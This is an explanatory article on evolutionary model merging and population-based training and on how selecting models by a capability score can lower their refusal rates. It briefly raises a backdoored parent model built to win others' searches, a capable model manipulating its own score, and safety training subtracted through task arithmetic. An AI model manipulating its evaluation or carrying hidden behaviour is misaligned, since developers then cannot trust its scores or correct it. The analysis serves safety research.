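# Evolutionary Model Merging and Population-Based Training: Selecting AI Models by Score and What Happens to Safety

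## How models are varied, merged and selected by score

Instead of training just one AI model, developers often make many candidates, test each one and keep those with the best scores. In many cases, they then use these to make another round of candidates. The first candidates may come from parallel training runs, from copies of one run saved at different times, or from arithmetically combining several finished models. The score used to rank them is called the fitness function, a term from evolutionary computation, and usually measures a skill such as translation or mathematics. The model with the best score may or may not still refuse dangerous requests as its developers trained it to.

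A neural network computes an output from an input using numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on a set of examples. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set, such as solved mathematics problems. Much safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

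Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before or during a training run, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the model's weights) or the number of passes through the data. Developers can't calculate in advance which learning rate will work best, so they try several. In the conventional recipe, as described in *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), they train multiple models with different hyperparameters, pick the one that is most accurate on a held-out validation set, and discard the rest.

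That recipe needs three separate sets of data. Developers fit the weights to training data and choose between candidates using validation data, which the weights have not been fitted to. But choosing is also a kind of fitting, because among a thousand candidates some will do well on the validation questions by luck. The winner is more likely than the others to be one of these, so its validation score tends to overstate its ability. Developers therefore hold back test data until they have chosen.

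In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) searched for a model that could solve school mathematics problems in Japanese. They ranked candidates on 1,069 problems and kept 250 others for the final test. They did not use the benchmark's public training problems for the search because the mathematics models in the merges had already trained on them, which made accurate evaluation impossible. Careful splitting of this kind guards against luck and memorisation, but if none of the data concern harmful requests, even a fair test score gives no information about how the model handles them.

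### What varies in each method

Population-based training varies both weights and hyperparameters. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train a group of models in parallel. At intervals, they replace a weak model's weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger one, then slightly alter the hyperparameters. They select models by the metric developers care about, which should correlate with the training objective but can differ from it, and need not be something gradient descent could optimise. In translation, for example, training can reduce prediction error while selection uses BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A developer could also select by refusal rate.

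Checkpoint souping averages several checkpoints, or several fine-tuned versions of one model, and varies only which ones are included, not how they are trained. A uniform soup includes all of them, while a greedy soup adds a candidate only if the resulting average does at least as well on validation data. The practice is now routine. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) describes a model for ordering search results whose deployment version was made by merging selected checkpoints from different data mixtures and training runs.

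Evolutionary merging keeps the parent models fixed and varies how it combines them. In the simplest version that Akiba and colleagues use, each parent has two settings, one for how much of its fine-tuning to keep and one for how heavily to count it, so three parents have six settings. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES proposes values for these settings, a merging program builds the corresponding seven-billion-weight model, and the share of problems that this model answers correctly is the fitness score for those values.

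Building candidate models takes little compute compared with scoring them. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source toolkit that reads a merging recipe from a short configuration file and can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Scoring 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems each, by contrast, requires more than a million answers. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) treats evaluation as the computational bottleneck of evolutionary merging. Each test added to the fitness function, including a safety test, increases the compute needed.

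### The arithmetic of merging

The simplest merge is a linear average. For two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

and for more than two, a weighted mean whose shares add up to one. The models must have the same architecture, since the operation pairs each weight in one with the weight at the same position in the other. They should normally also descend from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why: the hidden units of a network can change places without any change in what the network computes, so two networks that started from different random weights may hold the same feature in different positions, and their average mixes unrelated things. Fine-tuning from a common base mostly leaves the units where they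 were.

The survey also gives a bound on the damage. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $C$ limits how sharply it curves, then

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{C}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2 .$$

Merging parents that lie close together therefore loses little on average. The inequality applies to any sufficiently smooth loss, so it would also cover one that measured answers to harmful requests. It gives little assurance if one parent answers such requests badly, because it compares the merged model with the mean of the parents' losses rather than with the better parent's loss.

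Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between the two weight vectors where linear averaging follows a straight line. With $\Omega$ for the angle between the vectors,

$$\text{SLERP}(\theta_1,\theta_2;t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2 .$$

SLERP follows an arc between two vectors to preserve their length. Halfway between two vectors of length 1 at a right angle, the linear average has a length of only about 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint still has length 1. When the vectors point in almost the same direction, the two methods give almost the same result. SLERP combines only two models at a time, so *Querit-Reranker* merges longer lists by adding one checkpoint after another to the merged model. Practitioners usually apply SLERP separately to each layer.

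Both methods mix whole sets of weights. Task arithmetic works on what fine-tuning changed. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the weights of the fine-tuned model minus the weights of the base model, $\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}$. A merge adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k .$$

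With two parents and both $\lambda$ set to ½, this is the same as the linear average. But the coefficients do not have to add up to one, and a negative coefficient subtracts a behaviour, such as a tendency to use toxic language. The same operation could subtract the effect of safety training, since that is also a change to the weights.

Task vectors can interfere with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traces this interference to two sources: small changes that matter little to one model but dilute an important change in another, and changes of opposite sign that cancel out. Its method, TIES, has three steps. *Trim* keeps the largest entries of each task vector, by default the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. *Elect sign* adds up the remaining entries at each position and takes the sign of the total. *Merge* averages only the entries with the elected sign, ignoring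 zeros. The result is multiplied by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and added to the base weights.

Take two task vectors of three numbers each, in arbitrary units, and let trimming keep the two largest entries of each.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Task vector B | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| **Linear average** | **2** | **6** | **1** |
| A after trimming | 6 | 4 | 0 |
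| B after trimming | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum, which decides the sign | +4 | +12 | 0 |
| **TIES, with λ = 1** | **6** | **6** | **0** |

At position 1, averaging A's 6 and B's −2 gives 2, while TIES discards the −2 and keeps the 6. At position 2, the parents agree, so both methods give the same result. At position 3, the small change disappears.

Suppose A is a safety-trained parent and the 6 is part of what makes it refuse. TIES keeps the 6, while averaging cuts it by two thirds. But if B's first number were −7 instead of −2, the sum would be −1, so TIES would elect the negative sign, discard A's 6 and keep −7. Averaging would give −0.5. TIES resolves the conflict by the size of the numbers, regardless of what each weight does.

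DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out task vectors before another method combines them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero at random with probability $p$ and multiply the survivors by $1/(1-p)$:

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{(1-m_k)\odot\tau_k}{1-p}, \qquad m_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p),$$

where $m_k$ is a random string of zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At $p = 0.9$ nine entries in ten vanish and the rest grow tenfold. An entry survives with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is $(1-p)\cdot\tau/(1-p) = \tau$, exactly what it was, and the expected output of a linear layer stays the same as well. That holds on average over many random draws. A single draw on vector A at $p = 0.5$ might give (12, 0, 2). The hope is that thinned vectors collide less often, and the thinned vectors then go into task arithmetic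 or TIES.

Another family of methods stacks layers from different models into a new, often deeper model without changing the weights. Hobbyists call this frankenmerging, and Akiba and colleagues also search over such stacks. The weight-based methods remain the usual reference points. *Altair-Nidhogg* (November 2026), for example, again compares soups, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with joint training.

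Even without an evolutionary search, a merge made by hand is often the highest-scoring of a few candidates. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* chooses its scaling factor using held-out validation sets. *SimMerge* (2026) uses a variant of TIES that trims below a fixed threshold, which is also chosen using validation data.

### How researchers measure safety

The most common measure of safety is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It is easy to compute but can mislead, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to detect excessive refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 prompts that models should refuse in most applications, such as the same question about a person. The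 researchers sorted answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes answers that first decline and then help anyway. A useful safety score needs to measure both refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues add that their unsafe prompts are meant as a contrast, not a comprehensive safety test.

They read and labelled the answers themselves. That is impractical in a search over hundreds of merges, so researchers use judge models, which are language models or classifiers that take a request and an answer and label the answer safe or unsafe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers, although averages over many answers show broadly consistent trends. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which uses Chinese safety questions, found that no judge was best on every metric and that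 judges disagreed with the reference labels more often after the questions were adversarially reworded. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

When a judge compares two finished models, its errors on single answers may partly cancel out in the average. Selection requires a more reliable judge. If one candidate's faults are violent answers and another's are bad financial advice, a judge with the weakness just described will tend to rank the second higher, and the search will keep it.

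Studies of merging also define safety differently, so two studies can both report that a merge preserved safety but mean different things. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measures toxic text and hazardous knowledge. Both differ from refusal, since a model may know how to make a poison and decline to explain it. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) aims more broadly for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

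Refusal tests measure only part of alignment, the broader aim that a model should behave as its developers intend. The tests consist of harmful requests, so they cannot show whether a model lies in answer to an innocent question or takes damaging steps on its own during a legitimate task. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. It can occur in answers to ordinary questions, so a high refusal rate does not rule it out.

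The fitness function in the Japanese mathematics search counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, the language the researchers wanted the model to reason in. The score did not measure how a model responded to harmful requests, so two merges with equal accuracy would have tied even if one refused every such request and the other refused none.

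## What theory says about selecting models on a score

Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change another that nobody measured. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, wrote that artificial selection on one trait almost always changes others. A search that selects merged models by their mathematics score may therefore raise or lower their refusal rate, depending on how the two vary together among the candidates.

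### How selection shifts an unmeasured trait

Suppose a developer makes $n$ candidates, measures a score $M$ for each and keeps the highest. Let $S$ be a candidate's refusal rate in percent, which the developer does not measure. Assume that $M$ and $S$ are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the average $S$ of candidates with a given $M$ lies on a straight line. If their correlation is $r$, their means are $\mu_M$ and $\mu_S$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_S$, then

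$$S = \mu_S + r\,\sigma_S\,\frac{M-\mu_M}{\sigma_M} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of safety unrelated to the score. Ranking by $M$ favours neither high nor low values of $\varepsilon$, so the winner's $\varepsilon$ is zero on average. The winner's score lies on average $\kappa_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. Therefore

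$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{winner}}] - \mu_S = r\,\sigma_S\,\kappa_n .$$

The factor $\kappa_n$ grows slowly. It is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Real scores also contain luck. Reliability, written $h^2$, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in ability. If luck on the mathematics questions has nothing to do with safety, it weakens the link between score and safety by a factor of $h$, the square root of reliability. With $r$ now standing for the correlation between safety and true ability, the shift is $r\,h\,\sigma_S\,\kappa_n$. For $r = -0.2$, a reliability of 0.8, a standard deviation of 5 points and 1,000 candidates,

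$$-0.2 \times 0.894 \times 5 \times 3.24 \approx -2.9 \text{ points}.$$

If the average candidate refused 90% of harmful requests, the winner would refuse about 87% on average. The table gives the expected shift in points for other cases, with the same reliability and standard deviation.

| Correlation $r$ | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.4 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
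| −0.2 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −2.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.2 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +2.9 |

These are averages over many searches. When $r = 0$, the winner's safety is a random draw from the candidates, so it has about a 16% chance of falling more than 5 points below their mean. At $r = -0.2$, that chance roughly doubles, to a third. But more than a quarter of searches at $r = -0.2$ would still end with a winner safer than the average candidate, so the safety of one merged model is weak evidence about the sign of $r$.

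The baseline for measuring the effect of selection is the average candidate, which may differ from the parents. If merging itself weakens refusals, the average candidate already refuses less than its parents, and any effect of selection is in addition to that drop.

### The Price equation and the breeder's equation

Evolutionary biologists have a general formula for such changes, named after George Price. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, states it for the average of a trait $z$ in a population of parents and their offspring:

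$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $w$ is a parent's fitness, meaning its contribution to the next generation relative to the average, and $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The second term, transmission, covers everything that changes the trait between parent and offspring.

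When a developer keeps one model out of $n$, the winner has fitness $n$ and the others have fitness zero. Suppose four candidates refuse 95%, 90%, 85% and 90% of harmful requests, and the third wins because it has the best mathematics score. The average refusal rate is 90% and the winner's is 85%, so the covariance term is −5 points. If the developer copies the winner unchanged, the transmission term is zero. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and cannot be used by itself to predict the change. A prediction requires further assumptions, such as the normal distributions above.

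One such assumption gives the breeder's equation. If true ability rises on average by $h^2$ points for each point of measured score, then selecting models whose scores lie $D$ points above the mean yields a real gain of

$$R = h^2 D .$$

*Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* derives this result by putting that estimate of true ability into the covariance term. Replacing ability with safety in the same step gives the correlated response. *Lecture 6* (Walsh, 2018) writes this response as $i_x h_x h_y r_A \sigma_P(y)$, where $i_x$ is the strength of selection on trait $x$ and $r_A$ is the genetic correlation. This matches the formula that gave −2.9 points, since $h_y\sigma_P(y)$ is the standard deviation of the heritable part of trait $y$.

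Walsh warns against using the observed correlation between two traits. If breeders select parents that are 10 units above average on one trait and happen to be 5 above on another, the second trait may rise, fall or stay the same in the offspring, depending on the genetic correlation. Copying an AI model's weights preserves everything except its luck on the test. The relevant $r$ is therefore the correlation between true ability and true safety, which noisy tests tend to make look weaker. If the safety test had a reliability of only 0.5, and its errors were independent of those on the mathematics test, a true correlation of −0.2 would appear as about −0.13.

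### The winner's curse

Luck also inflates the winning score itself. If 1,000 independent candidates all have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 1,069 questions, the number that Akiba and colleagues used to rank merges, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1069}$, or about 1.5 percentage points. The best score would be about 3.24 standard errors, or 5 points, too high, so that candidate would appear to be 55% accurate. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

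In that example, the scores differ only by luck, so reliability is zero and selection would not shift safety at all. If the same test had a reliability of 0.8, true accuracy would vary between candidates with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The winner of 1,000 would then score about 11 points above the average candidate, with about 9 of those points real and 2 due to luck. Selecting on a more reliable test increases both the gain in the ability the developer wants and any side effect on safety.

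In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested a model of this kind on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. When the loops used 16 test items, the first accepted rewrites overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points, and the model implied 9.0. With 64 items, the average overstatement was 3.2 points, and the model implied 3.8. The model matched the results only on average, and in some individual settings it was wrong by several points. The experiments changed the instructions rather than the weights, but the statistics of choosing the highest score are the same.

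Most searches produce candidates that resemble each other, which reduces the winner's curse. If two models answer the same questions correctly, an easy set of questions raises both scores and doesn't change which one ranks higher. Only the questions on which they differ can make one win by luck. If the errors in every pair of candidates' scores have correlation $c$, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. Two models with 50% accuracy that are right or wrong together on 90% of questions have $c = 0.8$, so the 5 points would fall to about 2.2.

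Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that pairs of image classifiers were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.6, which would cut the overstatement by more than a third. They also found high similarity among models from a large hyperparameter search. Merges of the same parents are probably at least as similar. If the merges also differ little in safety, $\sigma_S$ is small, and so is the side effect of selection.

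An evolutionary algorithm uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, so it can also adapt to quirks of the questions. Mania and colleagues give an error of order $\sqrt{\ln n/N}$ for $n$ candidates fixed in advance and $N$ questions, but up to $\sqrt{n/N}$ for candidates chosen adaptively. Ignoring constants, the errors for 1,000 candidates and 1,069 questions are 8 and 97 percentage points. The second is a worst case, too large to guarantee anything. However, the replication studies that Mania and colleagues cite found little overfitting on popular image benchmarks after years of reuse.

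Selection inflates scores more on small test sets. Hu and Tang found that after up to 20 rounds on the same 16 items, the loops' scores exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 items. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The effect is smaller on public leaderboards, where the test sets are larger, but it still matters. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top score on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

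### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Suppose a developer wants a model that is both good at mathematics and safe, but measures only its mathematics score.

Regressional Goodhart is the general form of the winner's curse and arises with any imperfect measure. Choosing a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal, including luck and, if $r$ is negative, weaker refusals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle, since a developer who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly.

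Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates for which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Safety might be unrelated to the mathematics score over most of a search, then fall sharply once the mixing weights pass some threshold. The normal model excludes this because it assumes the same linear relationship holds at every score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising the measure further depends on how often large gaps between measure and goal occur. If very large gaps are common enough, further optimisation can reduce the goal; otherwise, it might only stop helping.

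Fresh test data doesn't always protect against the extremal form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on past data and the analyst separates the data properly, but the option the model ranks highest has an actual outcome of zero. The model predicts an outcome comparable to the true optimum because the option lies where the model is wrong. For a merge search, the corresponding precaution is to test the winner's own safety, since the safety of typical candidates may be a poor guide.

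Selection alone can produce both of these effects. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes the link between measure and goal. For example, fine-tuning a model on questions in the style of the test can raise its score without adding general mathematical ability. Methods that train between rounds of selection can change this link, but pure merge searches do not.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Someone could publish a parent model that has a hidden behaviour and is designed to score well in other people's searches. A sufficiently capable model could also manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says the models it studied were too weak for this to be expected, and advises caution in extending its results to stronger models.

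### How much one round of selection can do

There is a limit on how far one round of selection can move the candidates in any direction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions as the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, in units called nats. Let $u$ be the share of possible candidates that score below a given one. For a random candidate, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density over possible winners gives

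$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives about 5.9 nats. Earlier work had treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper studied selection among answers sampled from a language model. The bound is close to exact when repeated outcomes are rare. If there are only two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

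The same mathematics applies to a developer who samples whole models independently from a fixed distribution. Inequalities like those in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) limit how much an average can change for a given divergence. For a trait with normal tails, the mean can move by at most $\sigma_S\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a divergence of 5.9 nats, the limit is about 17 points, whatever the relationship between score and safety. The change of 2.9 points in the worked example is far below this limit.

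A related limit applies to rare failures. If one candidate in 10,000 has lost its safety training entirely, a search over 1,000 independent candidates has less than a 10% chance of producing any such model, so the chance that the winner is one is also below 10%. A candidate picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being one, so in the worst case selection can multiply the risk almost a thousandfold.

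### Whether the harm accumulates

These limits support an argument that evolutionary merging can do little harm. A search over three parents may adjust only six numbers, and it can't reach models outside the range those numbers allow. As the search settles on the best-scoring region, the candidates become more alike, so selection has less variation in safety to act on. If all the parents are safety-trained and the models between them behave similarly, even a very long search can reduce safety only slightly.

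Even a search over a few numbers can cover models that differ greatly in safety, which weakens this argument. Changing one mixing weight is enough to move from a safety-trained parent to one that refuses nothing. With only that weight to adjust, there may also be no way to improve one trait without worsening the other. In Walsh's example, two traits are perfectly correlated, and selecting for more of one and less of the other produces no response. Adding safety to the score, whether as a weighted sum or a minimum requirement, can help only if the search contains candidates that combine both traits.

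Repeated rounds of selection can lower safety much more than a single round. Ten rounds that each keep the best of 100 models use as many evaluations as one round that keeps the best of 1,000. At $r = -0.2$, each of the ten rounds would lower expected safety by 2.2 points, for a total of about 22, compared with 2.9 for the single round. The bound also rises, from 5.9 nats to as much as 36, relative to a line of models altered in the same way but never selected. The 22-point estimate assumes that every round restores the original variation and that $r$ stays constant. A search over fixed parents restores little variation, so it should lower safety much less in total.

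Gradient training between rounds can restore it. Population-based training does this throughout a run, and a developer can do the same by fine-tuning a merged model and merging it again. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the Price equation to describe natural selection and gradient learning in one mathematical form. In the simpler version above, the transmission term includes the effect of training between rounds. If each stretch of mathematics training lowered refusal by half a point, ten stretches would lower it by 5 points even at $r = 0$. Training that included examples of refusal could raise it instead.

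Hu and Tang derive a similar drift for the measured trait. If the proposed changes are all equally harmful and the test is noisy, a loop that keeps every apparent improvement makes the model steadily worse on that trait, even though each accepted change appeared to improve it. An unmeasured trait has even less protection, because the loop doesn't test for it and so can't reject a change for harming it.

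The correlation may also change as selection proceeds. Bohren and colleagues simulated nine generations of selection in which some genes improved two traits together and others improved one at the expense of the other. In one case the traits began uncorrelated, but selection on the first quickly used up the variation in a gene that improved both. Most of the remaining variation improved one trait at the expense of the other, so the second trait fell. They also cite an experiment on mice selected for growth on rich or poor diets. The correlations estimated from the two lines were almost equal for four generations, at 0.67 and 0.65, then diverged to 1.25 and −0.02. The same could happen with models if the easy changes that improve both score and safety run out first. An $r$ measured in the first round could therefore underestimate how much later selection reduces safety.

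The case that selection does little harm to safety is therefore fairly strong when a single search is run over fixed parents that are all about equally safe. It is weak when one parent is unsafe or when training and selection alternate for many rounds.

### What theory cannot settle

These formulas don't give the sign or size of $r$ in real models, and either sign is plausible. A badly chosen merge may damage both mathematical ability and refusal, which would make $r$ positive. But if a mathematics parent lost some of its safety training during fine-tuning, giving it more weight in the merge could raise the score and lower the refusal rate, which would make $r$ negative.

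In a single search, better mathematics might go with better refusal across all the candidates, including many broken merges, but with worse refusal among the top 50. Since selection takes the winner from the top, the overall correlation would be misleading. The value of $r$ also depends on the parents, the range of mixing weights and the tests, so a result from one search may not apply to another.

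Developers can measure the correlation between the selection score and safety by running a safety test on a sample of candidates as well as on the winner. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, they would need to score about 200 independent candidates on both measures, and more if the tests are noisy.

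## Experiments with population-based training

Since 2017, researchers have used population-based training to raise scores in games, translation, image generation and, more recently, language-model reasoning. Their papers contain little about safety, but they show how much the method improves the score used for selection and how noisy that score can be.

### The algorithm

Jaderberg and colleagues call each model in the population a worker. A worker has its own weights, hyperparameters and latest score, and it repeats five operations:

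1. *Step* updates the weights by gradient descent, using the worker's current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval* measures the worker's score on the metric that the developer cares about.
3. *Ready* checks whether the worker has trained for long enough since its last change. The researchers waited 2,000 steps in translation and between 1 and 10 million game steps in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.
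4. *Exploit* compares the worker with others and may replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
5. *Explore* alters the copied hyperparameters, usually by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

The worker then resumes training from the copied weights. At the end of the run, the developer keeps the worker with the highest score. Workers share storage for scores and checkpoints. They don't wait for each other or need a central coordinator.

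The researchers tried three rules for exploit. Under truncation selection, a worker in the bottom 20% copies a random worker from the top 20%, so in a population of 40 the worst eight copy from the best eight. In a binary tournament, a worker picks one random opponent and copies it if the opponent's score is higher. The third rule, which gives the most protection against luck, also picks one opponent but copies it only if a statistical test on each worker's last ten game scores finds a significant difference.

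Population-based training changes hyperparameters during the run, so it produces a schedule for each one rather than a single best value. In machine translation, training produced a learning-rate schedule that rose sharply early on and then decayed gradually, much like the one experts had tuned by hand.

### A toy problem with a hidden objective

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in which a developer can measure the true objective but can't differentiate it, so gradient descent has to use a substitute. The model has two weights, and the true objective is

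$$Q(\theta) = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1.2 when both weights are zero. The substitute depends on two hyperparameters, $h_0$ and $h_1$:

$$\hat Q(\theta \mid h) = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2).$$

Setting both hyperparameters to 1 would recover the true objective, but the developer doesn't know that. Two workers start at $\theta = (0.9, 0.9)$, where $Q = -0.42$, one with $h = (1, 0)$ and the other with $h = (0, 1)$.

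With fixed hyperparameters, the first worker reduces $\theta_0$ to zero but never changes $\theta_1$, because $\theta_1$ has no effect on its substitute objective. It ends with $Q = 1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$, although its substitute objective has reached the maximum of 1.2. The second worker ends with the same $Q$ because it reduces $\theta_1$ to zero and never changes $\theta_0$.

In population-based training, the weaker worker copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly changes its update direction. Suppose the first worker has reached (0.3, 0.9), where $Q = 0.30$, and the second (0.9, 0.4), where $Q = 0.23$. The second copies (0.3, 0.9) and continues reducing $\theta_2$. When $\theta_2$ falls to 0.4 again, $Q$ is 0.95, more than either worker could have reached alone. Repeated copying brings the population to the optimum. When the researchers tested copying weights and changing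 the update direction separately, copying accounted for most of the improvement.

Selection can therefore improve a metric that gradient descent never uses, but it can only correct for what that metric includes. Suppose a third weight controlled refusals and appeared in neither formula. Gradient descent would leave it unchanged, and a worker that copied a better one would inherit whatever value that worker had. In a real network, mathematics training might also change refusals, since the two behaviours share weights.

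### Results from 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues tested population-based training on game-playing agents, a translation model and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The baseline was a random search with the same number of workers for the game-playing agents, and carefully tuned settings for the translation model and the GANs.

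| Task | Workers | Measure | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | % of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English to German | 32 | BLEU, test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments give some evidence on overfitting. In translation, the gain was 0.52 BLEU points on the validation set used for selection and 0.35 on the test set. The winner's curse could explain the gap, but so could a difference between the two sets of sentences.

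For images, the researchers deliberately selected on one metric and reported another. The Inception score rates images using a classifier's outputs, so they used one classifier for selection and a different one for the final results. The gains were almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.44, which suggests that the population had not merely adapted to the first classifier. But the two scores are built the same way, so a shared fault could have gone unnoticed.

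With only ten workers, population-based training did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games. The researchers attribute poor results in small populations to the method being greedy. It copies whichever variant is best at the moment and can lose others that would have become better later. They recommend using 20 to 40 workers.

Even large populations lost most of their original diversity. In the Atari and image experiments for which the researchers drew family trees, every final worker descended from a single initial worker. If the initial workers had differed in some unmeasured trait, the whole final population would have inherited that one worker's version of it, except where later training changed it.

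### Game agents with evolved rewards

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let selection change the training objective. They trained 30 agents in a modified version of Quake III Arena to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents received only the screen image and their game points.

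A five-minute match involves thousands of actions but only one result, and an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for each of 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise these rewards, while population-based training adjusted the rewards to make the agent's team more likely to win.

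The researchers periodically paired each agent with another and estimated from past matches how likely a team of copies of one was to beat a team of copies of the other. They used a 70% threshold to decide whether the weaker agent should copy the stronger one's network, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

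Early in training, agents had a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later, this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. The agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen. Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans.

Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. On one fixed, complex map, the testers learned to win consistently after six hours by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. The population's own matches had not revealed this weakness. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games even after 12 hours of practice.

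Evolved rewards matter for safety because the developers control only the outer objective, which here is winning. Suppose they had added a penalty for an undesirable action that helped a team win. Agents with a smaller penalty would win more often and other agents would copy them, so over many rounds the penalty could shrink until it was negligible, though changes of 20% couldn't turn it into a reward.

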